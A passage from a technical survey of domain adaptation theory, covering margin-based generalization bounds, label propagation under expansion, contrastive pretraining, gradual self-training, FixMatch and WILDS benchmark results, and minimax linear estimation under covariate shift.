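The margin $m(f,x,y)$ is the smallest total disturbance, measured by $\sqrt{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}$, that makes the final output $h_k$ no longer give label $y$. It is zero if the network already misclassifies $x$. Multiplying each $\delta_i$ by the size of the previous layer's output keeps the disturbances comparable across layers.

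For networks that fit all their training data, Wei and Ma prove that the error on new data is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\sum_i\mathcal C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\text{average of }\frac1{m(f,x,y)^2}\text{ over the training data}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term. $\mathcal C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$, and for neural networks it grows with the size of the weights. The complexities add up across layers instead of multiplying, which removes the explicit exponential dependence on depth.

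For consistency, the relevant quantity is the robust margin $m_{\mathcal B}(f,x)$. This is the smallest all-layer margin among the altered copies of $x$, measured against the label that the network gives to $x$ itself. Choose a threshold $t>0$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the samples,

$$R_{\mathcal B}(g)\le\widehat{\mathbb P}\big[m_{\mathcal B}(f,x)\le t\big]+\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{\sum_i\sqrt w\,\lVert W_i\rVert_F}{t\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+p\log n}n}\right).$$

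$\widehat{\mathbb P}$ is the share among the sampled inputs, $p$ is the number of layers, $w$ is the largest layer width, and $\lVert W_i\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared weights in layer $i$. The $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. A similar bound holds for disagreement with the teacher. Raising the threshold makes the sampling term smaller, but more inputs then count as inconsistent.

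The practical version of the algorithm replaces both probabilities with these sample counts. Its guarantee under multiplicative expansion is

$$\varepsilon_T(g)\;\le\;\frac{8r}\gamma\left(\max\!\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\hat\mu+\Delta\right).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is $\mu$ plus the sampling terms above. $\Delta$ contains the same sampling terms and the share of source samples on which the true network agrees with the teacher with a margin of at most $t$. With a small $t$ and enough data, $\hat\mu$ approaches $\mu$ and $\Delta$ approaches zero, which recovers the original theorem.

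This can take a very large number of inputs, although the number is not exponential in the dimension. For a network with 50 layers, at 95% confidence and ignoring the hidden constants, the last term alone is 6% with 150,000 inputs from each distribution, roughly what ENTITY-30 provides. The bound in the vehicle example multiplies $\hat\mu$ by 144, so it is useless at this sample size. Reducing this one term to 0.1% would take about a billion inputs from each distribution. In practice, the finite-sample theorem shows which quantities matter, but a developer cannot use it to certify an error rate.

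### Conditions on the model and its training

Cai and colleagues assume that the algorithm finds the best classifier that meets the limit, and say that they do not study the optimisation. This is a large assumption for a neural network. The 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Real systems minimise smoother losses instead, with no guarantee of reaching the best solution.

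They also assume that the true labelling belongs to $G$. The proof uses this assumption once, to show that the chosen classifier disagrees with the teacher no more than the true labelling does, and a similar bound holds if the assumption is slightly violated. If the best classifier in $G$ meets the consistency limit but differs from the true labelling on a share $\beta$ of the source, the same steps give a bound that is larger by $2r\beta/\gamma$. In the vehicle example this is $7.2\beta$, so a model class that can match the true labelling on only 99% of the source adds 7.2 percentage points to the bound.

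The developer must also choose $\mu$ without knowing how consistent the true labelling is, because measuring that would require labels for target images and their altered copies. If $\mu$ is below the true value, the search excludes the true labelling and the guarantee no longer applies. Setting it ten times too high makes the bound ten times higher.

Consistency is a demanding requirement, because an input counts as inconsistent if the classifier labels even one altered copy of it differently. Checking a few random crops of each image cannot rule out such a copy. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024), which studies students that outperform weaker teachers, relaxes this condition. It only requires the classifier to give most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours. If a random input and a random neighbour of it get different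 labels 0.1% of the time, then at most 2% of inputs can disagree with more than 5% of their neighbours. The paper's bounds hold even if every input has some altered copy that the classifier labels differently.

In return, the data must satisfy a stronger form of expansion, in which a set's neighbourhood stays large even after removing a small fraction of the connections that lead to it. Lang and colleagues require this only of sets that the classifiers under consideration can produce, such as the inputs that one of them gets wrong. They prove that a finite labelled sample is enough to estimate ordinary expansion for these sets, given a way to generate neighbours. Checking expansion exactly for every possible subset is coNP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

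## Does real data have the connections that label propagation needs?

Label propagation can reach a target subpopulation only if a chain of similar inputs connects it to its source partner. Suppose every source photograph of a motorcycle was taken in daylight and every target photograph at night. If no crop or change of brightness brings a daylight photograph close to a night one, the two groups have no neighbours in common. A classifier can then label all the night-time motorcycles "person" without any inconsistency. The expansion factor $c$ is at most 1 in this case, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

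### Adding a dataset that fills the gap

Photographs taken at dusk might connect the two. Cai and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by letting the unlabelled data come from a third distribution $U$, which includes the source, the target and possibly much else. The algorithm now limits the classifier's inconsistency on $U$, and each subpopulation has to expand within $U$. As before, the teacher needs its margin $\gamma$ only on the source.

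A constant $\kappa\ge1$ describes how well $U$ covers the other two distributions. For every set of inputs $A$,

$$\mathbb P_S(A)\le\kappa\,\mathbb P_U(A)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb P_T(A)\le\kappa\,\mathbb P_U(A).$$

If source images make up a tenth of $U$ and nothing else in $U$ resembles them, $\kappa$ is at least 10. The target error is then at most

$$\varepsilon_T(g)\;\le\;\max\!\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\frac{4\kappa r\mu}{\gamma}.$$

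The earlier proof needs only one change. A minority set with probability $C$ under $U$ now has probability at most $\kappa C$ under the source or target, instead of at most $2C$. When $U$ is an equal mixture of the source and target, $\kappa=2$, which gives the original bound.

The paper states the condition on $\kappa$ separately within each subpopulation, but its proof needs the version above, which compares whole distributions. Under the paper's version, $U$ could contain so few motorcycles that a classifier inconsistent on all of them could still stay below the limit $\mu$.

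Extra data improves $c$ but also raises $\kappa$ by diluting the source and target, so a modest amount in the right place can improve the guarantee more than a large amount. In the earlier example, the two sides of a pair were Gaussians six standard deviations apart, with $r=1.8$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and the bound was at least $2{,}560\mu$. If we add a third Gaussian halfway between them and let $U$ draw equally from all three, the largest possible $c$ rises from 1.02 to 1.24 and $\kappa$ rises from 2 to 3, so the bound can be as low as $400\mu$. With five evenly spaced Gaussians in the gap instead of one, $c$ could reach 1.29, but $\kappa$ would be 7 and the bound at least $810\mu$.

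Different choices of $U$ turn the theorem into a statement about several familiar problems.

| Setting | What $U$ contains | Example of $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Source and target in equal parts | 2 |
| Semi-supervised learning | One distribution, which is also the source and the target | 1 |
| Domain expansion | The target, which includes the source | 10 if the source is a tenth of the target |
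| Domain extrapolation | A larger dataset that connects source and target | 3 with the single Gaussian above |
| Several source domains | All the source domains together | At least 5 if only one of five separate domains has labels |

In semi-supervised learning, the teacher may be a classifier trained on a few labels. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $c=1.5$, the student's error is at most $40\mu$, or 4% at $\mu=0.001$, even if the teacher is wrong a quarter of the time. The last row includes domain generalization, where the developer has no target data. The theorem covers this only if the source domains together contain everything the target can produce, either as raw inputs or in some feature space. No finite $\kappa$ exists for a hospital whose scans resemble nothing in $U$.

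### Connections from contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining learns features from unlabelled source and target images. It trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to copies of different images. The developer then trains a classifier on these features using source labels. Unlike DANN, the method has no training objective that explicitly makes source and target features similar.

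Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Connect, Not Collapse* why it can still work on the target. Two images are connected to the extent that both could be altered copies of the same original. The alterations are often drastic. A crop may keep only 8% of an image, such as a patch of fur that could belong to several animals, and removing the colour makes a photograph look more like a sketch.

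Their simplest example has four images: a clock and a butterfly, each as a sketch and as a photograph. Only the sketches have labels. Let $w_0$ be the connection of an image with itself, $w_d$ the connection between images that differ only in domain (sketch or photograph), $w_c$ between images that differ only in class, and $w_{dc}$ between images that differ in both. In the order clock sketch, butterfly sketch, clock photograph, butterfly photograph, the connections form the matrix

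$$A=\begin{pmatrix}w_0&w_c&w_d&w_{dc}\\w_c&w_0&w_{dc}&w_d\\w_d&w_{dc}&w_0&w_c\\w_{dc}&w_d&w_c&w_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $A$ has four eigenvectors. With the contrastive loss that they analyse, a network with three features per image learns the three with the largest eigenvalues and drops the fourth.

| What the feature separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same value for every image) | $w_0+w_d+w_c+w_{dc}$ |
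| Sketches from photographs | $w_0+w_c-w_d-w_{dc}$ |
| Clocks from butterflies | $w_0+w_d-w_c-w_{dc}$ |
| Clock sketch and butterfly photograph from the other two | $w_0+w_{dc}-w_d-w_c$ |

The last eigenvalue is the smallest if $w_d$ and $w_c$ are both larger than $w_{dc}$. For example, connections in the ratio $w_0:w_d:w_c:w_{dc}=10:3:4:1$ give eigenvalues of 18, 10, 8 and 4. Of the features the network keeps, only the one that separates clocks from butterflies differs between the two sketches, so a classifier trained on sketches relies on it and labels both photographs correctly.

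If we swap the values of $w_d$ and $w_{dc}$, the last two eigenvalues become 4 and 8. The network then drops the class feature and keeps the one that groups the clock sketch with the butterfly photograph. A classifier trained on the sketches as before now mislabels both photographs.

Shen and colleagues prove a version with many classes and many images, in which each pair of images is connected at random with a probability that depends only on whether their classes and domains match. The target error falls in inverse proportion to the number of images in each group, provided that images differing only in class and images differing only in domain are both more likely to be connected than images differing in both. A linear classifier can also identify the domain from the same features. This agrees with their experiments on DomainNet, where a classifier identified the domain with an error of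 8% from contrastive features and 14% from DANN's.

They compared the methods' target accuracy, using the same images and the same strong alterations for every method. In the contrastive row, the network first learned features from each task's source and target data, then trained on source labels.

| | DomainNet | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 37.7 | 63.3 | 52.5 |
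| DANN | 45.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 |
| SENTRY (self-training) | 25.8 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 44.9 | 75.1 | 62.0 |

Contrastive pretraining came within a percentage point of DANN's accuracy on DomainNet and beat it on both BREEDS tasks, where the target contains new subgroups. Adding unlabelled images from related domains raised its accuracy to 51.7% on DomainNet and to 82.0% and 65.9% on the BREEDS tasks, although the other methods did not have those images.

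### A weaker condition on the connections

In real data, images in the same group are not all equally well connected, so *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that they are. It assumes instead that each subgroup is well connected internally, and that target dogs have several times more connections to source dogs than to source cats.

This condition requires less of the data than label propagation does. Cai and colleagues count a connection between a dog and a cat as an inconsistency, so such connections have to be rare, while those between source dogs and target dogs have to be common. HaoChen and colleagues point out that this ordering cannot explain everything that contrastive features do. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, a dog-or-cat classifier transferred from photographs to sketches, and a photograph-or-sketch classifier transferred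 from dogs to cats. If the first transfer required same-class connections to be stronger than same-domain ones, the second would require the opposite, and only one could work. Both can work if each kind of connection only has to be stronger than connections between images that differ in both class and domain.

The classifier averages the features of each source class, multiplies each average by the covariance matrix of the features $t-1$ times, and assigns a target image to the class whose result best matches the image's features. The match score for a class approximates the chance that a random walk of $t$ steps along the connections, starting at the target image, ends in that source class. A walk from a target dog is more likely to end among source dogs than among source cats. Taking more steps reduces the error from using a limited number of features, but after too many steps, where the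 walk ends no longer depends on where it started.

On Living-17, this classifier reached 67.4% accuracy on the target with $t=1$ and 72.0% with $t=2$, against 54.7% for ordinary logistic regression on the same features. On Entity-30, it reached 62.3% with $t=1$ and 65.1% with $t=2$, against 46.4% for logistic regression. With $t=1$, the classifier was less accurate than logistic regression on the source, so choosing between them by source accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the target.

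The proof explains the direction of these results but not their size. Suppose there are $K$ classes and same-class connections between domains are $\tau$ times as strong as connections that cross both class and domain. When these same-class connections are not too rare, the target error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{K}{\tau v^8}\,\log^2\frac1u.$$

Here $u$ is an upper bound on the share of an image's connections that leave its subgroup, and $v$ is the smallest share of connections that any part making up at most half of a subgroup has with the rest of that subgroup. For 17 classes, $v=0.5$ and $u=0.01$, this expression falls below 1 only if $\tau$ exceeds about 92,000, even ignoring the hidden constant.

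### Measuring connections in real images

Shen and colleagues estimated the connections directly. They took altered images from two groups, such as photographs of clocks and sketches of clocks, and trained a classifier to tell which group each image came from. A high error means the alterations often make the two groups look alike. The table gives the average error in per cent. "From scratch" means the classifier had no pretraining, and CLIP is a network pretrained on images and text from the internet.

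| The two groups differ in | Living-17, from scratch | DomainNet, from scratch | DomainNet, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 36.6 | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Class only | 21.4 | 32.9 | 1.4 |
| Both | 19.6 | 25.1 | 0.5 |

Groups that differ in both class and domain were always the easiest to separate, as the theory of contrastive pretraining requires. On Living-17, where the two "domains" are different subgroups of the same classes, the classifier confused domains much more often than classes, which is also what label propagation needs. On DomainNet, the classifier trained from scratch confused classes more often, while CLIP confused domains more often. Shen and colleagues note that classifiers trained from scratch on so few images may exaggerate the connections between groups.

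These estimates also help to predict which transfers work. Shen and colleagues divided each of the "domain only" and "class only" estimates by the "both" estimate, then fitted a formula with two exponents to the 12 DomainNet transfers. It explained 78% of the variation in the accuracy of contrastive pretraining, measured relative to the worst transfer to the same target. For DANN and the other baselines, it explained only 21% on average. However, 12 points are few for fitting two exponents. The larger exponent was also 14.9, so a 5% increase in the ratio doubles the predicted value.

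An experiment that changed the pretraining data gives stronger evidence. On Living-17, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to separate source images from target images, then pretrained a model only on the images that were easiest to classify. These images do the least to connect the domains. At all five subset sizes they tried, target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than after pretraining on random subsets of the same size.

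These measurements don't measure expansion, which concerns every part of a subpopulation. A group of covered motorcycles that resembled nothing else would barely change an average over all motorcycles, but labels could not propagate to it. The classifiers were also given only random alterations, while the consistency error covers every permitted one. The measurements therefore make the assumptions more plausible for these images but don't give a value for $c$ or $\mu$.

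### Moving through intermediate domains

Some shifts happen gradually, so unlabelled data may exist from the time between the source and the target. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) uses such data in chronological order. A classifier trained on the source assigns pseudolabels to the first intermediate domain, a new classifier is trained on those pseudolabels, and this repeats until the target is reached. Each step should be small enough for most pseudolabels to be right.

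One dataset contains portraits of American high school seniors, with gender as the label. The source portraits date from 1905 to 1935 and the target portraits from 1969 to 1973, with 14,000 unlabelled portraits in between. A second dataset contains handwritten digits, rotated by at most 5 degrees in the source and at least 55 degrees in the target. A third is a simulated dataset of drifting Gaussians. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

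| | Gaussians | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the target | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

The order matters a lot for the digits. When all the data is pooled, the source classifier also has to label digits rotated by 50 degrees, and the new classifier learns the source classifier's mistakes.

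Mistakes can also accumulate over the steps. Kumar and colleagues analyse linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most $R$. They use the ramp loss, which is 0 if the score favours the right label by at least 1, 1 if it favours the wrong label, and linear in between. Suppose that every input moves by at most $\rho$ from one domain to the next, and that $\rho R<1$. Each score then changes by at most $\rho R$, so any input that the old classifier gets wrong after the move had a loss of at least $1-\rho R$ before it. If the average loss before the move was $L$, the fraction of pseudolabels that are wrong is at most $L/(1-\rho R)$.

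Wrong pseudolabels count twice in the bound on the next classifier. They raise the training loss of the best classifier, which sets the standard for the new one, and they hide some of the new classifier's real mistakes. Its true loss is therefore at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L+\alpha^*+\text{sampling error},$$

where $\alpha^*$ is the smallest loss any permitted classifier can achieve on the new domain. With $\beta=2/(1-\rho R)$ and a starting loss of $L_0\ge\alpha^*$, the loss after $T$ steps is at most $\beta^{T+1}$ times the sum of $L_0$ and the sampling error.

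Smaller steps reduce $\beta$, but never below 2, so taking too many steps makes the bound worse. Suppose the inputs move by $2/R$ in total and the sample is unlimited. Four equal steps give $\beta=4$ and multiply the starting loss by up to 1,024. Three steps multiply it by up to 1,296, and ten steps by up to about 24,000. If the starting loss is 0.01%, the bound guarantees a final loss of at most about 10% with four steps, but guarantees nothing with ten.

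Kumar and colleagues show that exponential growth can actually occur by constructing a sequence of domains in which the loss after T steps is at least ½ · 2^(T/2) times the starting loss, until this bound reaches 50%. For example, a starting loss of 1% becomes at least 32% after 12 steps. They also show that the loss grows at most linearly if the domains are all the same. If each class is a round Gaussian whose centre moves slowly, and the starting classifier is close to the best one, repeated updates can recover the best classifier at every step, so errors do not accumulate. This last result assumes unlimited data and an exact solution to each training problem.

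*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) sets up the same procedure for a general class of classifiers. A simple argument shows when errors add up instead of multiplying. Suppose moving to the next domain raises the current classifier's error by at most $s$, and the new classifier disagrees with its pseudolabels on at most a share $d$ of that domain. The error then rises by at most $s+d$ per step, so an initial error of $e_0$ becomes at most

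$$e_0+T(s+d).$$

With $e_0=2\%$, $s=1\%$, $d=0.5\%$ and ten steps, the bound is 17%. But if $s$ limits the increase in error at each step for every classifier, the source classifier has an error of at most 12% without any adaptation, so an additive bound like this does not show that gradual training helps. Gradual training helps when retraining restores a classifier's margin, so that it stays accurate after the next small shift, while the source classifier would fail after several shifts.

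Regularisation maintains that margin. A classifier's predictions already match its own pseudolabels, so without a limit on its weights it can reduce the loss by becoming more confident, without changing any prediction. When Kumar and colleagues removed dropout and batch normalisation from the networks, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 45.8% on the digits and from 82.6% to 76.5% on the portraits. More data did not close the gap.

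The intermediate inputs must also lie between source and target. In another test, each intermediate domain mixed digits rotated by at most 5 degrees with digits rotated by at least 55 degrees, and the share of the second group rose gradually. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with self-training directly on the target. Subpopulation shift can also lack inputs between source and target. If motorcycles slowly replace cars over ten years, each year's data differ little from the previous year's, but no photograph shows anything between a car and a motorcycle.

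### FixMatch on unseen subgroups

Cai and colleagues tested label propagation with FixMatch, a method originally designed for data with few labels. FixMatch makes a weakly altered copy of each unlabelled image and a strongly altered one. If the network is confident about the weak copy, its prediction becomes the label for the strong copy. With $x_i$ for labelled images and $u_j$ for unlabelled ones, the training loss is

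$$\frac1n\sum_i\ell\big(f(\text{weak}(x_i)),y_i\big)+\frac\lambda m\sum_{j\,:\,\text{confidence}\,\ge\,0.95}\ell\big(f(\text{strong}(u_j)),\hat y_j\big),$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of images and $\hat y_j$ is the prediction for the weak copy of $u_j$. Cai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10. This loss rewards consistency on sampled alterations, while the theorem sets a strict limit for all permitted ones. FixMatch also uses the network's own predictions on the target, which the theoretical algorithm ignores.

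The test used ENTITY-30, with about 157,000 labelled source images and 150,000 unlabelled target images. Every method started from SwAV, a network with contrastive pretraining. The table gives average percentage accuracy over three runs. MDD is another method that matches distributions.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Source training only | 91.9 | 56.7 |
| DANN | 92.8 | 61.0 |
| MDD | 92.7 | 64.0 |
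| FixMatch | 90.9 | 72.6 |

FixMatch started from the source-trained network in the first row, which misclassified 43% of target images. That error rate is too high for the theorem of Wei and colleagues to apply, but not for the bound of Cai and colleagues. In the theory of Cai and colleagues, the source error can also fall, but FixMatch raised it by one percentage point.

SwAV pretraining helped all of the methods, and distribution alignment helped FixMatch. SwAV had learned from the whole unlabelled ImageNet training set, which includes the target images, so some connections between source and target subgroups may have existed before adaptation began. Distribution alignment pushes FixMatch's predictions towards the class shares of the labelled data. Without it, FixMatch's target accuracy was 68.5%, still 4.5 points above MDD's. Alignment suits ENTITY-30 because its source and target have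 nearly the same class shares by design. If the shares had changed, alignment would have pushed some correct predictions towards the wrong class.

The size of the gain also depends on how well the source-only baseline is trained. Shen and colleagues reached 62.0% on Entity-30 by contrastive pretraining on a smaller set of images, followed by training on source labels. HaoChen and colleagues gained 19 points by changing only the final classifier. These experiments differ in their training, and possibly in how they split the subgroups, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that part of FixMatch's 16-point gain over the baseline could come from better use of features that already connected the subgroups.

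The gains were small on older benchmarks, where source and target differ mainly in style. Cai and colleagues first trained with MDD, to bring the styles closer together, and then with FixMatch. Average accuracy rose from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31, which contains office objects from a shopping website and two kinds of camera. It rose from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home, which adds artistic images and clip art. Transfers from clip art to product images and to photographs each gained 3.2 points, but the three transfers to clip art gained at most 0.2. FixMatch added training time, which may account for some of the gain.

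Newer methods have raised these scores. *SPA++* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds one graph linking similar source images and another for the target, then trains the features so that the two graphs have similar eigenvalues. Each target image gets a pseudolabel from its neighbours' confident predictions, and a consistency term penalises different predictions on altered copies of the same image. The reported scores are 92.1% on Office-31, 77.2% on Office-Home and 62.1% on DomainNet, where source training alone gave 43.3%. Without the consistency term, the method reached 75.3% on Office-Home. Clip art remains the hardest target there, at 61% to 64%, while every other transfer reached at least 76%.

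### Unlabelled data outside the standard benchmarks

Benchmarks such as Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects, and researchers know many harmless ways to alter such pictures. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues tested a wider range of data. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets and compared methods that use these examples with ordinary supervised training. The table shows performance on new domains or, for the two text datasets, on the groups where the model does worst. Higher is better, but each row has its own measure. "Noisy Student" fully trains a teacher model before the teacher assigns pseudolabels. "Pretraining" means SwAV for images and predicting hidden words for text.

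| | Supervised only | DANN | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | 82.0 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites | 34.8 | 34.6 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals in camera traps | 32.2 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from satellites | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in fields | 50.5 | – | – | 49.3 | – |
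| Activity of molecules | 28.3 | 20.4 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments | 66.6 | – | – | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 54.2 | 53.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

Only the first two datasets show clear gains. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the lack of clear gains on the others, because the same implementations, except for one matching method, beat supervised training on a standard transfer from photographs to sketches.

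Differences in the available alterations explain much of the pattern. Tissue slides from different hospitals differ in their staining, and random colour changes imitate that difference. These changes raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% even in supervised training. In the wheat images, the task is to draw a box around each wheat head, and a standard alteration such as cropping can remove a head and so change the right answer. In the terms of the theory, the true labelling would then have a large consistency error. Researchers have no comparably reliable alterations for molecules, and Sagawa and colleagues used none for text. Without altered copies, an input has no neighbours through which a label could spread.

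Predicting wealth poses another difficulty because the target is a number, and pseudolabeling does not carry over directly from classification. But SwAV pretraining, which does not use the final task, also failed to help. The satellite images have seven channels instead of the usual three, and the standard augmentations made no difference to supervised training either.

The 819,000 unlabelled camera-trap images came from 3,215 extra cameras, not from the target cameras. They could help only by connecting the source cameras to the target cameras, which is the role of $U$ in the covering theorem. No method that used them improved on supervised training, so the amount of extra data was not enough by itself.

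FixMatch did much worse than supervised training on the tissue slides, though it did well on ENTITY-30. Sagawa and colleagues suspect this is because FixMatch updates pseudolabels in every batch from the start of training, when many are wrong. Noisy Student, which creates pseudolabels only after the teacher is fully trained, did better than supervised training on the same slides. Cai and colleagues also trained their network fully on the source before applying FixMatch, which may partly explain their better result.

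Adaptation methods are also harder to tune than supervised training, because they have more settings and the developer has no target labels to help choose them. Sagawa and colleagues tuned on labelled validation data from other domains, but the best settings for those domains may not be the best for the target.

Some datasets also have true labels for the "unlabelled" examples. Training on these labels raised accuracy on land use from 34.8% to 58.7%, so the images contained far more useful information than Noisy Student's three-point gain suggests. On the camera traps, the score rose from 32.2 to 44.0. On toxic comments and Amazon reviews, the true labels added less than three points, so even a method that propagated every label correctly would have gained little.

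## What is the best linear predictor when the input distribution changes?

Unlike label propagation, linear regression doesn't need a chain of similar inputs, because the same coefficients apply to every input. If the price of a house is a fixed amount per square metre plus a fixed amount per room, sales of small houses help to price large ones, even if no medium-sized houses have been sold. But if nearly all houses in the source have four rooms, the price per room is hard to estimate precisely, and the error matters much more in a target where the number of rooms varies widely.

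Lei and colleagues look for the estimator that best handles a change in the input distribution. As before, each label is $x^\top\beta^*$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, but the noise is now Gaussian. The learner has $n$ labelled source examples. It also knows how the target inputs vary and that $\beta^*$ has length at most $b$. An estimator is linear if each estimated coefficient is a weighted sum of the observed labels, with weights that may depend on the inputs in any way. The minimax linear risk is the smallest worst-case excess risk that a linear estimator can achieve.

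### What the source labels reveal

Two second-moment matrices describe the inputs:

$$\hat\Sigma_S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_ix_i^\top\ \text{(source sample)},\qquad \Sigma_T=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}[xx^\top]\ \text{(target)}.$$

For a unit vector $u$, $u^\top\Sigma_Tu$ is the mean squared component of the target inputs along $u$. The excess risk of an estimate $\hat\beta$ is $(\hat\beta-\beta^*)^\top\Sigma_T(\hat\beta-\beta^*)$, so the target distribution affects the problem only through $\Sigma_T$.

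Least squares picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the source. If $X$ has the source inputs as its rows and $y$ is the vector of labels, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta_{LS}=\frac1n\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}X^\top y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\Big(\beta^*,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}\Big).$$

It is right on average, and most precise in the directions where the source inputs vary most.

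This estimate is also a sufficient statistic, so once we know $\hat\beta_{LS}$, the labels contain no further information about $\beta^*$. The labels are the sum of the fitted values $X\hat\beta_{LS}$ and the residuals, which consist only of noise that is independent of the errors in $\hat\beta_{LS}$. A linear estimator that also used the residuals would have the same bias and more variance. The best linear estimator therefore has the form $C\hat\beta_{LS}$ for some matrix $C$.

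Least squares is the case $C=I$, and its excess risk is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T\hat\Sigma_S^{-1})$, where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. This can be small even when the density ratio is very large. In the earlier Gaussian example, the mean of each of 40 coordinates moved by 0.5, which divided the effective sample size of importance weighting by about 22,000. For least squares with 40 coefficients and a large source sample, the same shift raises the excess risk only from $40\sigma^2/n$ to $50\sigma^2/n$. Weighting the source examples would be a mistake here because the unweighted estimate is already unbiased, and no other unbiased linear estimator has a smaller variance.

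### How much to shrink each direction

Some bias can be worth accepting if it reduces the variance enough. For a general matrix $C$, the worst-case excess risk is

$$\max_{\lVert\beta^*\rVert\le b}\big\lVert\Sigma_T^{1/2}(C-I)\beta^*\big\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_TC\hat\Sigma_S^{-1}C^\top\big).$$

The first term is the squared bias for the least favourable coefficients, and the second is the variance.

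Lei and colleagues first solve the case where $\hat\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ have the same eigenvectors. We can then rotate the inputs to make both matrices diagonal. Let $s_i$ and $t_i$ be their eigenvalues, the mean squares of coordinate $i$ in the source and target. In these coordinates, some diagonal $C$ is optimal. Flipping the sign of a coordinate leaves the problem unchanged, so it turns any $C$ into another with the same risk. Averaging over all such flips removes the off-diagonal entries, and because the risk is convex in $C$, the average is no worse.

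The estimator therefore multiplies each least-squares coefficient by a factor $c_i$ between 0 and 1. The least favourable $\beta^*$ puts its whole length in the direction where the bias costs most, so the worst-case risk is

$$b^2\max_i\,t_i(1-c_i)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{t_i}{s_i}c_i^2.$$

Let $\lambda$ be the largest value of $\sqrt{t_i}\,(1-c_i)$. For a given $\lambda$, the variance is smallest when every factor is as low as this limit allows, which means

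$$c_i=\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t_i}}\Big)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The risk is now a function of $\lambda$ alone, $b^2\lambda^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{t_i}{s_i}c_i^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac1{s_i}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{t_i}}{\lambda}-1\Big)_+=b^2.$$

Multiplying this condition by $\lambda^2$ gives an expression for the squared bias $b^2\lambda^2$. Adding it to the variance gives the minimax linear risk:

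$$R_L=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_i\frac{t_i}{s_i}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t_i}}\Big)_+.$$

The estimator shrinks coefficients most in the directions that matter least on the target. An error in one of these coefficients adds little to the target error, so the estimator can remove a large share of the coefficient before the bias reaches the common limit $\lambda$. If $\sqrt{t_i}\le\lambda$, it sets the coefficient to zero. The source eigenvalues affect the shrinkage factors only through $\lambda$. When the source data contain little information about directions that matter on the target, $\lambda$ rises and all the coefficients shrink more.

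Lei and colleagues obtain the same formula from Pinsker's theorem, a classical result about estimating a vector $\theta$ in an ellipsoid from one noisy observation of each coordinate. The noise is Gaussian, and its variance may differ between coordinates. Setting $\theta_i=\sqrt{t_i}\,\beta^*_i$ turns the regression problem into this one, since the limit on the length of $\beta^*$ becomes the ellipsoid $\sum_i\theta_i^2/t_i\le b^2$.

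Pinsker's theorem also describes the coefficients against which the estimator protects. The same estimator has the lowest average risk when the coefficients are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s_i}\Big(\frac{\sqrt{t_i}}{\lambda}-1\Big)_+.$$

These variances add up to $b^2$. They are largest in directions that are important on the target and poorly measured in the source.

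### An example with two directions

Let $s=(1,\,0.1)$ and $t=(0.1,\,1)$, so that the direction with little variation in the source is the one that matters most on the target. Let $\sigma^2/n=0.01$ and $b=1$. If neither direction is dropped, the condition for $\lambda$ is

$$0.01\Big[\Big(\frac{0.316}{\lambda}-1\Big)+10\Big(\frac1\lambda-1\Big)\Big]=1,$$

which gives $\lambda=10.316/111\approx0.093$. The estimator keeps $1-0.093/0.316=71\%$ of the first least-squares coefficient and 91% of the second. Its worst-case risk is

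$$R_L=0.01\,(0.1\times0.71+10\times0.91)\approx0.091.$$

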